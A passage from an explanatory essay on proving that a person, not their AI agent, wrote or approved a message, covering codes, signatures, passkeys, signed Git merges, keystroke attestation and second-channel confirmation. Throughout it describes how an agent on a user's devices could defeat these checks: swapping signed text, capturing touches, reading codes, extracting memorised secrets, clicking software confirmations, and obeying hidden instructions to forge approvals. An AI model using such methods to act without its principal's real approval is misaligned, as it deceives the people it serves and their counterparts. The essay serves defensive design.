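1234 → 1034 → 5428 → 3828 → 5163

Ruth gives the builder 5163 in person. The other four values are her codes, starting from the right.

| Email | Code Ruth sends | What the builder checks | What he stores next |
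|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3828 | F(3828) = 5163 | 3828 |
| Second | 5428 | F(5428) = 3828 | 5428 |
| Third | 1034 | F(1034) = 5428 | 1034 |
| Fourth | 1234 | F(1234) = 1034 | Nothing; they need a new chain |

After the first email, the agent knows 3828. It can compute F(3828), but that gives 5163, which Ruth has already used. To find her next code, it would have to run F backwards, looking for a number whose square leaves a remainder of 3828. With numbers this small it could try all 7,387 possibilities, but a real one-way function has far too many to try.

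Collecting many old codes doesn't help the agent either. Anyone can compute the earlier codes from the latest one by applying F repeatedly, so they add no information. Lamport argued that if the old codes did reveal the next one, an intruder could compute them all from the latest code and use them to find the next. That would reverse F, which contradicts the assumption that F is one-way.

The chain still works if an email is lost. If the first email never arrives and the builder receives 5428, applying F once gives 3828, which he doesn't recognise, but applying it again gives 5163, which he does. He can then accept 5428 and check the next code against it.

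Lists and chains stop an agent from reusing old codes, but their codes, like time-based ones, don't depend on the email's text. If the agent can hold back Ruth's email, it can put her code, which the builder has never seen, on an email of its own.

### Codes computed over the message

Ruth can prevent this kind of switch by making the code depend on her words as well as on the secret. This is the shared-key authentication code introduced earlier. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, define a widely used version, built from a hash function H:

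code = H(K ⊕ opad, H(K ⊕ ipad, message))

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ, and *ipad* and *opad* are two fixed, public strings. The computation combines the key K with ipad using ⊕, appends the message and hashes the whole. It then combines K with opad in the same way, appends the first hash and hashes again.

If the agent changes £6,400 to £6,900, the code no longer matches the email. The agent can't compute a matching code without the key, and it can't reuse codes from older emails because they were computed from different text. A keyed code is therefore the first marker in this family that can show that the person adopted an exact text.

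People need a device to compute these codes. *OCRA* (M'Raihi, Rydell and colleagues, 2011) describes a scheme for small tokens, such as those some banks issue. The recipient's system sends a number that it derives from the data the user is to approve. The user enters the number into the token, which combines it with the key and displays a code, normally six digits long. This is much shorter than the 80 bits, or about 24 digits, that Krawczyk and colleagues recommend as a minimum. Six digits may still be enough if the builder stops trusting the emails after a few wrong codes, because an agent without the key can test a guess only by sending it, and each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

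Deciding what Ruth should type into the token is harder. By default OCRA accepts up to eight digits, so she can't enter her whole email. If her laptop converts the email into eight digits, the agent can show her one email and give her the number for another, and she has no way to notice. She is safer entering the important facts herself, for instance 64000712 for £6,400 and a start on 7 December. The agent then can't change the price or the date without making the code wrong, but it can still change everything else, including the sentence about scaffolding in front of her door.

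The same input also always produces the same code. If the input is only a price and Ruth approves a £200 extra in March, her agent can reuse that code to approve another £200 extra in April. M'Raihi and colleagues warn of this replay risk when the OCRA computation leaves out both a counter and the time. Including either one prevents the replay, as does including a fresh random number from the builder.

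OCRA recommends a tamper-resistant device for the user's key but also allows a software version. If Ruth ran the software version on her laptop, an agent operating that laptop could use it as easily as she could.

### Answers computed in the head

An agent with access to every device Ruth owns still doesn't know a secret that exists only in her memory, but she has to use the secret without revealing it. In *Secure Human Identification Protocols*, Hopper and Blum looked for a method that needs no equipment, so that it would work even for a traveller who has lost their luggage. Their method lets a person prove knowledge of a secret many times in front of an eavesdropper. In *Authenticating Pervasive Devices with Human Protocols*, Juels and Weis later adapted it to cheap radio tags, which, like people, have little memory and compute slowly.

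Ruth and the builder agree on a secret string of ones and zeros. In each round he sends her a random string of the same length, called the *challenge*. She counts the ones in the challenge at the positions where the secret has a 1, and answers 0 if the count is even or 1 if it is odd.

Suppose the secret is 10110 and the challenge is 11010. The secret has ones in the first, third and fourth positions, where the challenge has 1, 0 and 1. The count is two, so Ruth answers 0. Someone who doesn't know the secret has a 50% chance of guessing this answer, so the builder asks for many rounds.

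If Ruth always answered correctly, an agent reading the exchange would soon learn her secret. The answer above shows that the first, second and fourth bits of the secret contain an even number of ones, and each further round gives another such equation. Once the agent has about as many independent equations as the secret has bits, it can solve them by *Gaussian elimination*, the usual method for sets of linear equations.

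Ruth therefore gives the wrong answer on purpose in some randomly chosen rounds. This makes some of the agent's equations false. Because the agent doesn't know which ones, ordinary elimination combines them with the true ones and produces a wrong secret. The builder knows the secret, so he can count the errors and check that there aren't too many.

Take 30 rounds in which Ruth answers wrongly 10% of the time, and suppose the builder accepts up to six errors. She will make three on average. Her chance of making no more than six is

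Σ C(30, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9³⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.974, summed over i = 0 to 6

where C(30, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 30 answers are wrong. For someone who guesses, all 2³⁰ patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely, and 768,212 of them have six errors or fewer. The chance of passing is

768,212 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.0007

Ruth passes about 97% of the time and a guesser about 0.07%, or one time in 1,400.

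The limit of six matters because Ruth would fail about 35% of the time under Hopper and Blum's rule, which accepts only as many errors as the error rate predicts, here three. With the limit of six, an agent that could guess in a thousand sessions would have a roughly even chance of passing at least once, so the builder should count failures. Ruth fails twice in a row only about once in 1,500 pairs of sessions, so two failures together are a good reason to phone her.

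### Secrets short enough to remember

Finding the secret from a set of answers, some of them wrong, is a well-studied problem called *learning parity with noise*. Nobody had an efficient method for it when Hopper and Blum wrote, and the best method they knew takes time that grows almost exponentially with the length of the secret. This protects only long secrets, because an agent can find a short one by trying every possibility.

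Suppose Ruth has memorised 20 bits. There are about a million strings of that length, and the agent can test each one against the sessions it has seen in her mailbox. A wrong string agrees with her answers about half the time, so it has the same 0.07% chance of passing a session as a guesser. The expected number of wrong strings left is about 750 after one session, about 0.5 after two, and less than 0.001 after three. Ruth's real secret has a 92% chance of passing all three, and if it doesn't, the agent can pick the string with the fewest errors overall.

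A laptop that checks a billion answers a second can do this in about 0.03 seconds. A 40-bit secret, about as hard to remember as a twelve-digit number, has about a million times as many possibilities and would take the same laptop about nine hours.

Hopper and Blum tried to make a memorized secret more secure by using decimal digits. The challenge becomes a long row of digits, and the secret is a small set of positions in it. The person adds the digits at those positions and gives the last digit of the sum, or sometimes a random digit instead. With 1,000 digits and 19 secret positions, the best attack they knew takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, far more than an ordinary computer can manage.

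Hopper and Blum tested a smaller version, with 200 digits and 15 secret positions, on a Coke machine in their department's lounge. Anyone who passed got a free Coke. In one week, 54 people made 195 attempts and passed 155 times. A successful attempt took seven rounds and an average of 166 seconds. Even with logins this slow, the same attack would need only about 55 trillion steps against this version, which would take about 15 hours at a billion steps a second, leaving aside the memory required. Hopper and Blum themselves called their protocols impractical. If Ruth gets her phone to do the sums, the phone has to hold the secret too.

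### Repeated questions

An agent that manages Ruth's inbox may be able to show her challenges that seem to come from the builder, rather than only watching real ones. This would defeat the basic protocol however long her secret is. The agent can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, which filters out Ruth's deliberate errors. With an error rate of 10%, the majority of nine answers is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

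For a 20-bit secret, the agent can choose 20 challenges, each with a single 1 in a different position, so that each correct answer is one bit of the secret. If it sends each challenge nine times, it recovers the whole secret with about 98% probability in 180 rounds, the length of six ordinary sessions. These challenges might make Ruth suspicious, so the agent can instead use ordinary-looking ones, shuffle the repeats, and solve the resulting equations for the secret.

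Juels and Weis proposed a repair for their radio tags. The tag has a second secret and begins each round by sending a random string. Its answer combines two parities, one computed from the challenge and the first secret, and the other from the tag's string and the second secret. Repeating the challenge no longer isolates the first parity, because the tag's string changes every time. Juels and Weis considered this inappropriate for people, who would have to produce a long random string in every round.

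Hopper and Blum designed a different protocol that lets the user detect tampered challenges. It requires at least 576 additions for a one-in-a-million chance of error.

In all of these versions, Ruth's answers also don't depend on what her email says, so the agent can pass on the builder's genuine challenges, let her answer them, and change the price before or after she answers.

### Markers that the recipient can forge

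The builder holds the same secret as Ruth, so he can produce her code word, time-based codes, keyed codes and answers to challenges. This does no harm when he is deciding whether to order slates, because he knows he didn't forge the message. But if they end up in court and he shows the judge an email with a correct code, Ruth can reply that he computed it.

Some systems are designed to have this property. Signal's *Simplifying OTR deniability* explains that with Off-the-Record Messaging (OTR), an encryption protocol for chats, recipients can be sure who sent a message but can't prove it to anyone else. Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer, in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP*, argued that most social conversations online should work this way. They contrasted OTR with digital signatures, which give strong proof of authorship that some jurisdictions accept as legally valid. Ruth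 may prefer deniability when she gossips with her sister, but her builder may want her digital signature before starting on a £6,400 roof.

A hash chain is a partial exception because the builder stores only the last value he received, so he can't produce Ruth's next code before she sends it. Once he has the code, he can attach it to any text and claim they came together, so the code still wouldn't convince a judge of what she wrote.

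A shared secret is also exposed if the builder's own agent can read it. If he keeps his copy of the key on a phone or in a mailbox that the agent operates, the agent can produce Ruth's codes. A stranger could then use hidden instructions to make the agent show the builder a forged approval. The secret has to be kept where neither agent can reach it, but Ruth can check this only for her own agent.

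Storing no secret at the recipient's end avoids this. *T/Key* (2017) applies the idea to time-based codes, citing attacks on companies that followed a breach of RSA SecurID, a widely used login token. The user's phone builds a hash chain of perhaps two million values and gives the server only the last one. Such a chain would last nearly two years at one value every 30 seconds. Someone who breaks into the server cannot compute a future code from what is stored there, and neither could an agent on the builder's phone. Ruth's phone still holds the start of the chain, so an agent that can read it can compute every code in advance.

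## Signed messages and proof that a person was present

A digital signature, like a code computed over the message, fits only the exact text that Ruth signed. Her builder could produce the code himself but not the signature, so the signature would carry more weight with a judge. But an agent on her laptop doesn't have to forge a signature if it can sign with her key.

### How signing works

RSA is one of the oldest signature methods still in wide use, and its arithmetic is easy to follow with small numbers. Ruth's software picks two primes, 11 and 23, and multiplies them to get 253. Her public key is 253 and the exponent 3. Her private key is the exponent 147, which the software chooses so that 3 × 147 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (11 − 1) × (23 − 1), or 220.

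1. The software hashes Ruth's email. Suppose that a toy hash gives 85.
2. It raises 85 to the power 147, divides by 253 and keeps the remainder, which is 101. This is the signature, and it goes out with the email.
3. The builder's software raises 101 to the power 3, which gives 1,030,301, and divides by 253. The remainder is 85.
4. It hashes the email that arrived. If the result is also 85, the signature is valid.

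If the agent changes £6,400 to £6,900 after Ruth has signed, the hash in the last step will be a different number, say 190, and the signature check will fail.

Anyone who can split 253 into 11 and 23 can work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor in a reasonable time. Many newer systems use elliptic curves, which involve different arithmetic but follow the same steps.

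### How the builder learns the public key

A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key matching the public key on the builder's computer. If that public key came in an email from Ruth's account, her agent could have made its own key pair and sent him the public half, and every email it signed after that would pass his check. An email that reads "New laptop, here's my new key" has the same problem.

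It is safest to hand over the key in person, in Ruth's kitchen. Unlike a code word, a public key does no harm if the agent sees it, so she can also email it and then read out a short hash of it, called a *fingerprint*, when they next meet.

Other ways of publishing keys often depend on access to the same account. Many services list a user's public keys on a settings page, where an agent with enough access can add another. Certificate authorities are companies that sign statements that a key belongs to a particular person or address. To certify a key for an email address, some require only a reply to a message sent there, and Ruth's agent can reply as easily as she can.

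### How an agent gets a signature

The private key may be in a file that the agent can read. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, writes that coding agents inherit "whatever credentials sit in the developer's environment". These include SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to other computers and can also use to sign. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of a software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, with the help of AI tools already installed there. A passphrase can keep a key file encrypted, but an agent that sees somebody type the passphrase can use it to decrypt the file.

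An agent can also get signatures without access to the key itself. To avoid typing a passphrase for every signature, people unlock a key once and leave it with a background program that signs on request. Other programs running under the same user account can usually request signatures too.

Or the agent can use a mail program that signs everything. If Ruth has turned that setting on, every email her agent sends from the program carries her signature. Most mail providers also add their own signature to outgoing mail, but it shows only that the message went through the provider's servers.

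In each case the cryptography worked, but the builder still has no evidence that Ruth saw the email. Moving the key into a secure chip doesn't change this if the chip signs any message that software sends it. The agent can't copy the key to another machine, but it can still sign emails with it on Ruth's laptop.

### Keys that require a touch

Some devices also make a *presence check*, a hardware test that a person touched the device or unlocked it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The most familiar is the security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly. It creates the private key internally, never releases it, and signs only after a touch on a metal contact. Ruth's agent can write an email and request a signature, but the key doesn't sign it until somebody touches the contact.

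Ruth's touch still has to approve the request she intended. If she expects to log in somewhere and the agent sends its request first, her touch may approve the agent's email. Ganesan points out that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature, so the security key can't distinguish her request from the agent's.

A PIN adds less protection against an agent than against a thief. A security key without a keypad relies on the computer for PIN entry, so an agent that can read the keyboard may learn the PIN, though it still could not supply the physical touch that the key requires. A fingerprint reader on the key itself avoids the need to type a PIN on the computer.

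### What a passkey signs

Passkeys rely on the WebAuthn standard. Its current version is *Web Authentication* (2026) from W3C, which publishes many of the web's technical standards. In WebAuthn, an authenticator is the device or program that holds the private key.

When Ruth logs in to a website with a passkey, the site sends a random *challenge*. Her browser combines it with the site's address and the type of operation to make the *client data*, then sends a hash of this to the authenticator. The authenticator adds some information of its own, the *authenticator data*, and signs the two together:

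signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The symbol ‖ means placing one string after the other, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function that produces 32 bytes. For an ordinary login, the authenticator data is 37 bytes long. The first 32 bytes are a hash of the site's domain name, the next byte holds the flags, and the last four hold a counter.

The flags are yes-or-no values packed into a single number. A touch or similar action sets the *user presence* flag, which adds 1. A successful PIN, fingerprint or face check sets the *user verification* flag, which adds 4. A further flag adds 8 if the authenticator allows copies of the key on other devices, and another adds 16 if the key currently has a backup. Three values are common:

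| Flags | What the authenticator reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody was present; the key stays on one device |
| 5 | Somebody was present and passed a PIN, fingerprint or face check; the key stays on one device |
| 29 | Somebody was present and passed a check; the key can be copied between devices and has a backup |

W3C describes user verification as evidence that the same user took part each time, but it doesn't identify Ruth by name. W3C adds that the "same user" may be several people if they share a PIN or have all enrolled their fingerprints. If Ruth's son has enrolled his thumbprint on her tablet, his approval produces the same flags as hers.

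A website that wants more than a touch must also set verification to "required". WebAuthn's default is "preferred", and with that setting, a site following W3C's procedure ignores the verification flag when it checks the signature.

The counter is a partial defence against copied keys. If it doesn't increase from one signature to the next, two copies of the key may be in use, but the site can't tell which one made the latest signature. Some authenticators leave the counter at zero, and theirs provides no information.

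### One sentence from typing to verification

A challenge is normally random, but it can also carry a statement. Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* explains how a site can replace the random challenge with the hash of a document. (Yubico makes a widely used security key, the YubiKey.)

Suppose the builder's website has a page for approving work, and Ruth registered her security key there while he was in her kitchen. The device created a new pair of cryptographic keys for that site, kept the private key and gave the site the public one. Now she wants to approve the roof.

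1. Ruth types "Go ahead with the roof at £6,400." This is 33 characters, or 34 bytes in the usual encoding, where the pound sign takes two. The website stores the exact bytes, because even an extra space would change the hash.
2. The website picks a fresh random number, joins it to the sentence and hashes the result. The 32-byte hash is the challenge.
3. Ruth's browser puts the challenge into the client data with the website's address, which the browser fills in itself. It hashes the client data and sends the hash to her security key.
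4. The security key blinks. Ruth enters her PIN and touches the contact.
5. The security key sets the flags to 5, raises its counter, and signs the 37 bytes of authenticator data followed by the 32-byte hash.
6. The website recomputes the challenge from the stored sentence and random number, and compares it with the one in the client data. It checks the website's address, the domain hash, both flags and the counter, then verifies the signature with Ruth's public key.

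The site has to keep the client data and authenticator data with the signature, because nobody can check the signature without them. It also has to keep the sentence and the random number. With these records and the public key, the builder, Ruth or a judge can repeat the calculation years later.

Yubico's description uses only the document's hash as the challenge. The random number in step 2 is worth adding because it prevents replay, as it does with the token codes in OCRA.

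A passkey works only for the site where the person registered it, so Ruth can't use this one to sign an ordinary email. She could paste the email into the approval page, or she and the builder could use a signing service they both trust.

### What you see is what you sign

In the worked example, the security key received only a hash, which looks like random characters, and it had no screen to display even the hash. W3C says the authenticator signs the client data but is "otherwise not interested in its contents". If the authenticator has no display, the browser may show the prompt.

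An agent that operates the browser can exploit this gap. Ruth types £6,400 and sees £6,400 on the screen, but the agent sends the website a sentence with £6,900 in it. The website hashes the sentence it received, Ruth touches her key, and every check in step 6 succeeds. The builder now has her genuine signature on a sentence she has never seen or adopted, although the records all suggest that she adopted it.

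The builder could cheat in the same way, since he runs the website. He can't forge Ruth's signature, but his page could show her one price and request her signature on another. This is a reason to use an independent signing service for anything expensive.

Security engineers call the missing property *what you see is what you sign*. A device provides it if it shows the person the text on its own screen and computes the hash from that same text. Hardware wallets, which sign cryptocurrency payments, are meant to work this way. Foundation, which makes them, asks whether the right person approved the exact action "on a surface the agent cannot control". The company has a commercial interest in that question, but the builder needs to answer it too.

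A small screen can fit a payment's amount and destination but not a roofing contract, which few people would read there anyway. Phones have larger screens, but in W3C's example of a phone used as an authenticator, the phone shows a menu of accounts and information about the requesting site, with no document text. The first version of WebAuthn had an optional extension for displaying a transaction's text on the authenticator, but W3C has since dropped it. An app could show the whole text and hash it on the phone, provided that the agent doesn't also operate the phone. When the recipient confirms through a second channel, it matters a great deal who writes the text of such a prompt.

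### Passkeys that an agent can operate

Ganesan writes that passkeys require a human gesture each time and that an autonomous program can't operate them. This is true of a security key with a metal contact, but the W3C also allows authenticators that are ordinary software, and many password managers now store passkeys. With these, the gesture may be a click on a "Confirm" button. An agent that controls a laptop's screen may be able to click it if the password manager is unlocked.

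The password manager also sets the flags. If it counts a click as presence and the earlier unlocking as verification, the website may receive the same flags as it would after a fingerprint check. W3C acknowledges that, in an extreme case, authenticator data can be no more trustworthy than the client data from the browser. How easily an agent could obtain these flags depends on the product. A password manager that requires the operating system's fingerprint check for each request is much safer than one that stays unlocked for hours.

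A website can ask for *attestation* when a person registers a passkey. This is usually a statement about what kind of authenticator made the passkey, signed with a key that the manufacturer put in the device. The website can then accept only models it knows require a physical touch. W3C says that without such a statement, the authenticator "provides no guarantees about its operation". The website can also refuse passkeys that can be copied, since an agent might use a copy on another device. Ganesan recommends single-device passkeys for people who approve an agent's actions.

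These precautions have drawbacks. If Ruth loses a single-device key, she can't restore it from a backup, so she should register two in advance. A small builder is unlikely to examine attestation certificates himself, so he would depend on a signing service to do it and to decide which devices are acceptable.

### What a touch shows

Suppose Ruth uses a hardware key and a trustworthy screen shows her the whole text. Her touch on the key is then good evidence that she adopted the text, but it isn't evidence that she wrote it, because she can sign her agent's draft exactly as she would sign her own.

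Even adoption depends on her having read the text. W3C's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but the flags record only the gesture that usually goes with consent. If the agent asks for forty touches a day, she will probably stop reading. Partly for this reason, Ganesan limits approvals to actions listed in advance, and says user studies are still needed to find out whether people review them carefully.

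When a login challenge carries a document, a touch is also ambiguous, because Ruth makes the same gesture to log in to the builder's site as to approve a £6,400 roof there. An agent could get her approval by opening the approval page just when she expects to log in. The technique is also awkward for programmers. In 2024, a developer on a W3C mailing list described putting arbitrary data into the challenge as one of several "hacks" and called the whole arrangement "gross".

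### Separate keys for signing

Yubico's newer firmware, version 5.8, includes an experimental extension, previewSign. It creates a separate key for signing, which keeps the login key from becoming a general-purpose signing key, according to Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys*. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* states that the device signs exactly the bytes it receives and requires one touch for each signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature using ordinary software, so Ruth could use previewSign for PDFs or emails as well as on one website.

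Because previewSign signs only those bytes, its signature lacks the presence and verification flags that a WebAuthn signature covers. The builder therefore can't tell from the signature alone that anyone touched the YubiKey. He has to know from another source, such as attestation at registration, that this key signs only after a touch. The YubiKey also still doesn't show Ruth the text, so using a separate key doesn't prevent an agent from swapping the document before it is hashed.

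Yubico's *Code and connections* reports on a hackathon where several teams used the previewSign extension to require a tap before an AI agent could move money or change a database. Some teams hashed the payee, amount, action and a nonce together, and showed that changing one byte after approval made verification fail. These were prototypes built at the manufacturer's own event, and Yubico warns developers not to use the extension in production. Delitz (2026) reported in *Passkey Signing* in September that no stable browser supported it. A W3C community group is working on signing documents with passkeys.

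Ganesan's design, which nobody has fully built, gives the agent its own keys instead of the person's. The agent has a mandate, which is a signed statement of what it may do. Each of its signatures carries one flag for acting within that mandate and another for the person's approval of the specific action. When the approval flag is set, the agent's signature must come with the person's own passkey signature over a hash of the details. A recipient could then tell whether the person only authorised the agent to act or also adopted the specific action, which a single signature in Ruth's name doesn't allow.

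### Signed merges in software

Programmers can already separate an agent's work from their own approval with ordinary tools. Most keep their code in Git, which records each set of changes as a *commit*. A commit includes an author's name, but this is only text that the software fills in, so an agent's commits may carry the name of the person it works for. A signature is harder to fake, and Git can sign commits with an SSH key stored on a security key that signs only when someone touches it.

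Under this arrangement, the agent works on a separate branch of the project and leaves its commits unsigned. When it has finished, the person reviews the combined changes and merges them into the main branch. The merge creates a new commit, which the person signs by touching the security key.

That one signature covers everything that went into the merge. Each Git commit contains a hash of the project's files and the hashes of the commits immediately before it, which contain the hashes of earlier ones. If someone later alters even one line in one of the agent's commits, that commit's hash changes and the history no longer matches the signed merge. The person has therefore adopted an exact version of the code without claiming to have written it. The merge needs only one touch from the person, even if the agent made fifty commits.

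The arrangement works only if the details are right:

- Git sometimes merges by simply moving the main branch forward, without making a new commit. The person then has nothing to sign, so the project should require a merge commit every time.
- If the person merges with the button on GitHub, the most popular site for hosting code, GitHub signs the merge with its own key and marks it "Verified". An agent that is logged in as the person can press the same button.
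- SSH software lets users create hardware keys that don't require a touch, so the project needs to know which kind each person has.
- The server should reject any change to the main branch without a signature from an approved key, and the agent must not be able to edit the list of approved keys.

A security key can't display code, just as it can't display contracts, so the reviewer should check the changes and make the merge on a machine that the agent doesn't operate. Even then, the signature would be valid whether or not the reviewer had read the changes.

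### Proof that a person typed

A computer could look for evidence of a person in ordinary keyboard and mouse use instead of asking for an extra touch. *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that did this to fight spam from infected computers. A small program, the *attester*, ran separately from the operating system, where malware couldn't tamper with it. Before a mail program sent an email, the attester checked whether anyone had just used the keyboard or mouse. If so, it signed a hash of the whole email, including the sender, the recipient and the text. The receiving server could then treat the email as more likely to come from a person.

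Gummadi and colleagues tested the idea on a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel, combined with records of spam and other attacks. They estimated that it would stop 92% of the spam that got past a well-tuned filter, without flagging any legitimate email.

They knew that malware could "harvest" real activity by waiting for the user to type and then requesting a signature for its own email, so they limited signatures to one per second. This seriously hinders a spammer who wants to send tens of thousands of emails in a few hours, but Ruth's agent needs only one signature to agree to the wrong price. When she types "settle the roof with the builder" into the agent's chat window, she produces the activity that the attester checks for, and an email that the agent sends a moment later would qualify for a signature.

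Gummadi and colleagues considered two designs that would have served Ruth better. In one, the attester would take over the screen and keyboard and ask the user whether to approve the email. This would have come close to "what you see is what you sign", but they rejected it because tired users end up always clicking "OK". In the other, the attester would compare recent keystrokes with the email's text and raise an alarm if too little of it matched. They rejected this as too complicated because people switch windows, delete words and paste things in.

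More recent systems are meant to detect from typing rhythm whether a person composed a text. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, tested a measure that divides the standard deviation of the gaps between keystrokes by the average gap. People type unevenly and score about 0.99 on average, while simple automated input scores about 0.15. A threshold of about 0.27 separated the two perfectly in 13,000 human sessions and 5,000 simulated ones.

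But the threshold did not detect copying. In 34 sessions, participants typed out essays written by a language model. These sessions also averaged 0.99, and all of them passed. Software that imitated human typing rhythm also passed. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would have rejected 16% of genuine typists while accepting 59% of the best imitations. Condrey concludes that such systems can confirm that a person operated the keyboard, but not that the person composed the text.

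*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) proposes relating the timing of keystrokes to the content, on the theory that composing a difficult passage leaves different traces from copying it. The proposal still needs a study in which the same people compose and copy, and tests on people who write in a second language, type on phones or have motor impairments, who might pause for other reasons. A detailed record of someone's typing can also reveal what they deleted. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) aims to address this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact about data without revealing the data.

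Copying matters less to the builder than to a teacher marking an essay. If Ruth types out her agent's draft by hand, that doesn't show she composed it. But every word has passed in front of her, which is better evidence that she adopts the message as her own than a touch at the end to approve it.

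## Confirmation through a second channel

All the markers described so far arrive with the message. Ruth's builder can also ask her about the message through a *second channel*, which security engineers call an *out-of-band* channel. For example, he can phone her, read out the two sentences about the roof, and ask whether she stands by them. He and Ruth don't need to set up keys or codes, but he needs a way to reach her that her agent can't answer.

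### Calls, prompts and meetings

A call is most reliable when the builder makes it himself, to a number he had before the message came. The number at the bottom of the email is unreliable because the agent could have changed it. An incoming call is weaker evidence, since callers can fake the displayed number and software can imitate a voice.

He should read Ruth the email's exact words, because she might say yes to "Is everything all right with the roof?" without ever having heard of the £6,400 price. But busy people also say yes to things read to them over the phone, so he could first ask her what price they settled on, then read out the email after she has named the figure herself.

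If the agent wrote and sent the email while Ruth was at work, she may be hearing it for the first time when the builder calls. If she decides to stand by it, she has adopted it from then on, even though she hadn't when it was sent. The call reveals who wrote the email only if the builder asks and Ruth answers truthfully.

A prompt on the phone serves much the same purpose without a conversation. The builder's website, or a signing service, sends the text to an app on Ruth's phone, and she taps "Approve" or "Deny". Companies already use such prompts to confirm logins. Some prompts used to show a number on both the computer and the phone and ask the user to approve if the two matched. NIST no longer accepts this method because it makes people more likely to approve without comparing the numbers, especially when an attacker sends repeated prompts until they give in. The user now has to copy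 the number from one device to the other.

NIST allows the number to be copied from phone to computer or from computer to phone, but the direction matters if an agent operates the computer. If the number arrives on the phone and Ruth types it into her laptop, the agent can read it and may be able to use it for its own request. If the laptop displays the number and Ruth types it into her phone, the agent gains nothing from seeing it, because the answer has to come from the phone.

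Meeting in person is the hardest method to fake. The builder can show Ruth a printed copy of the email, and she can correct it in pen. Meeting is also the slowest method, so it makes the most sense for large commitments and for exchanging the phone numbers and keys that the other methods need.

### What makes a channel independent

An agent may be able to take part in both an email exchange and a phone call, even though the two seem separate because they use different equipment. NIST counts two channels as separate even if they end on the same device, as long as the device doesn't leak information between them without the user's participation. A laptop with a mail program and an encrypted chat app might meet that condition. Once an agent operates the desktop, it can read both windows, so the condition fails even though neither app has changed.

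Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly*, propose a criterion for approvals of an agent's actions. Someone who has taken over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that follows. They judge independence by what the agent controls, so a passkey on the agent's own machine fails, although it could be a good defence against a thief elsewhere. They also mention two agents that distrusted an email and then sought confirmation from the account they suspected.

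The right check depends on whether the agent can reply on a channel or only read it. If the agent can see Ruth's text messages but can't send any, the builder can still text her a question and trust the reply. Texting her a code and asking for it back by email wouldn't confirm that she replied, because the agent could read the code and email it to him.

### Checking Ruth's channels

Suppose Ruth's agent has access to her email, chat accounts and calendar, and full control of her desktop computer. She also owns a mobile phone. The table lists ways the builder might try to confirm the price.

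| Route | Independent of the agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reply by email or chat | No | The agent can write the reply |
| Code sent by email | No | The agent can read the code and return it |
| Calendar invitation titled "Confirm roof at £6,400" | No | The agent can accept it |
| Text message that also appears on the desktop | No | The agent can read it and usually answer it |
| Text message that appears only on the phone | Yes | The agent can't see it, provided that the number still leads to Ruth's phone |
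| Incoming call that seems to be from Ruth | No | The agent may be able to place calls |
| Builder's call to Ruth's mobile | Usually | It must ring only on the phone |
| Prompt in an app on the phone | Usually | Nobody must be able to approve it from the desktop |
| Meeting in person | Yes | The agent can't attend |

Emailed codes aren't a secure form of confirmation, even when no agent is involved. NIST bars email for out-of-band authentication because a password alone may open the mailbox and because others may intercept or reroute the message. Ruth's agent can read the codes without her password or any interception, because she has given it permission to read her mail.

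Text messages are easier to misjudge. Ruth may have forgotten that she set her phone years ago to mirror them to her computer, where an agent could read them. An agent that runs on the phone can also see them by reading notifications, as Muse apparently did with a Meta employee's Signal messages.

Many people also let their mobile calls ring on their computer, and some let an automated assistant answer. Internet phone numbers often ring in a desktop app. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the current guidelines dropped an earlier ban on using these numbers for out-of-band authentication. A service can therefore follow the guidelines and still send a code to a number that the agent can answer.

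Even without access to Ruth's phone, her agent may be able to change where her calls go if her desktop browser is logged in to her mobile operator's website. NIST advises services to look for warning signs such as a new SIM card or a number recently moved to another operator.

The phone may also be less separate than it looks. In 2014 VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, found that someone who controlled a person's browser could use their Google account to install apps on their Android phone. The shared account linked two devices that people relied on to be separate. *How Anywhere Computing Just Killed Your Phone-Based Two-Factor Authentication* (Konoth, van der Veen and Bos, 2017) is an academic account of the problem. The details have probably changed since then, but VUSec's advice still applies to someone with an agent on the desktop. Ruth can use different accounts on her computer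 and her phone, or take confirmations on a basic phone that doesn't run apps.

If mirroring and call forwarding are off and the accounts are separate, Ruth can confirm a statement by text, call or prompt on her mobile without her agent being able to use those routes. The routes aren't independent, because a thief with her unlocked phone can answer on all three. The builder can't see the phone and account settings, so Ruth has to check them and tell him in person which route to use.

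### Payments altered after login

Banks faced a similar problem in the 2000s, when criminals began infecting customers' browsers with malware. In a *man-in-the-browser* attack, the customer logs in and enters a payment. The malware changes the account number, and sometimes the amount, before the request reaches the bank, but the screen still shows the customer what she typed. A stronger login doesn't help, because the real customer has logged in. An agent that operates Ruth's browser could also change her requests without her seeing it, although it wasn't built to steal.

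This malware was so widespread that most banks adopted a second factor, according to VUSec. Texting codes to customers' phones worked because the malware was confined to the computer. Criminals then wrote phone malware that intercepted the text messages.

Some banks instead issued card readers, which are handheld devices with a keypad and a small screen. Barclays introduced its version in 2007. The customer inserts her bank card, enters her PIN and reads off a code that the card's chip helped compute. A login code needs no further input, so it contains no payment details. To approve a transfer, she also types in the amount and the recipient's account number, and the code is then valid only for those details, as with the OCRA tokens. She has to copy the account number from a source she trusts, such as a paper invoice, because the malware may have altered the one on her screen.

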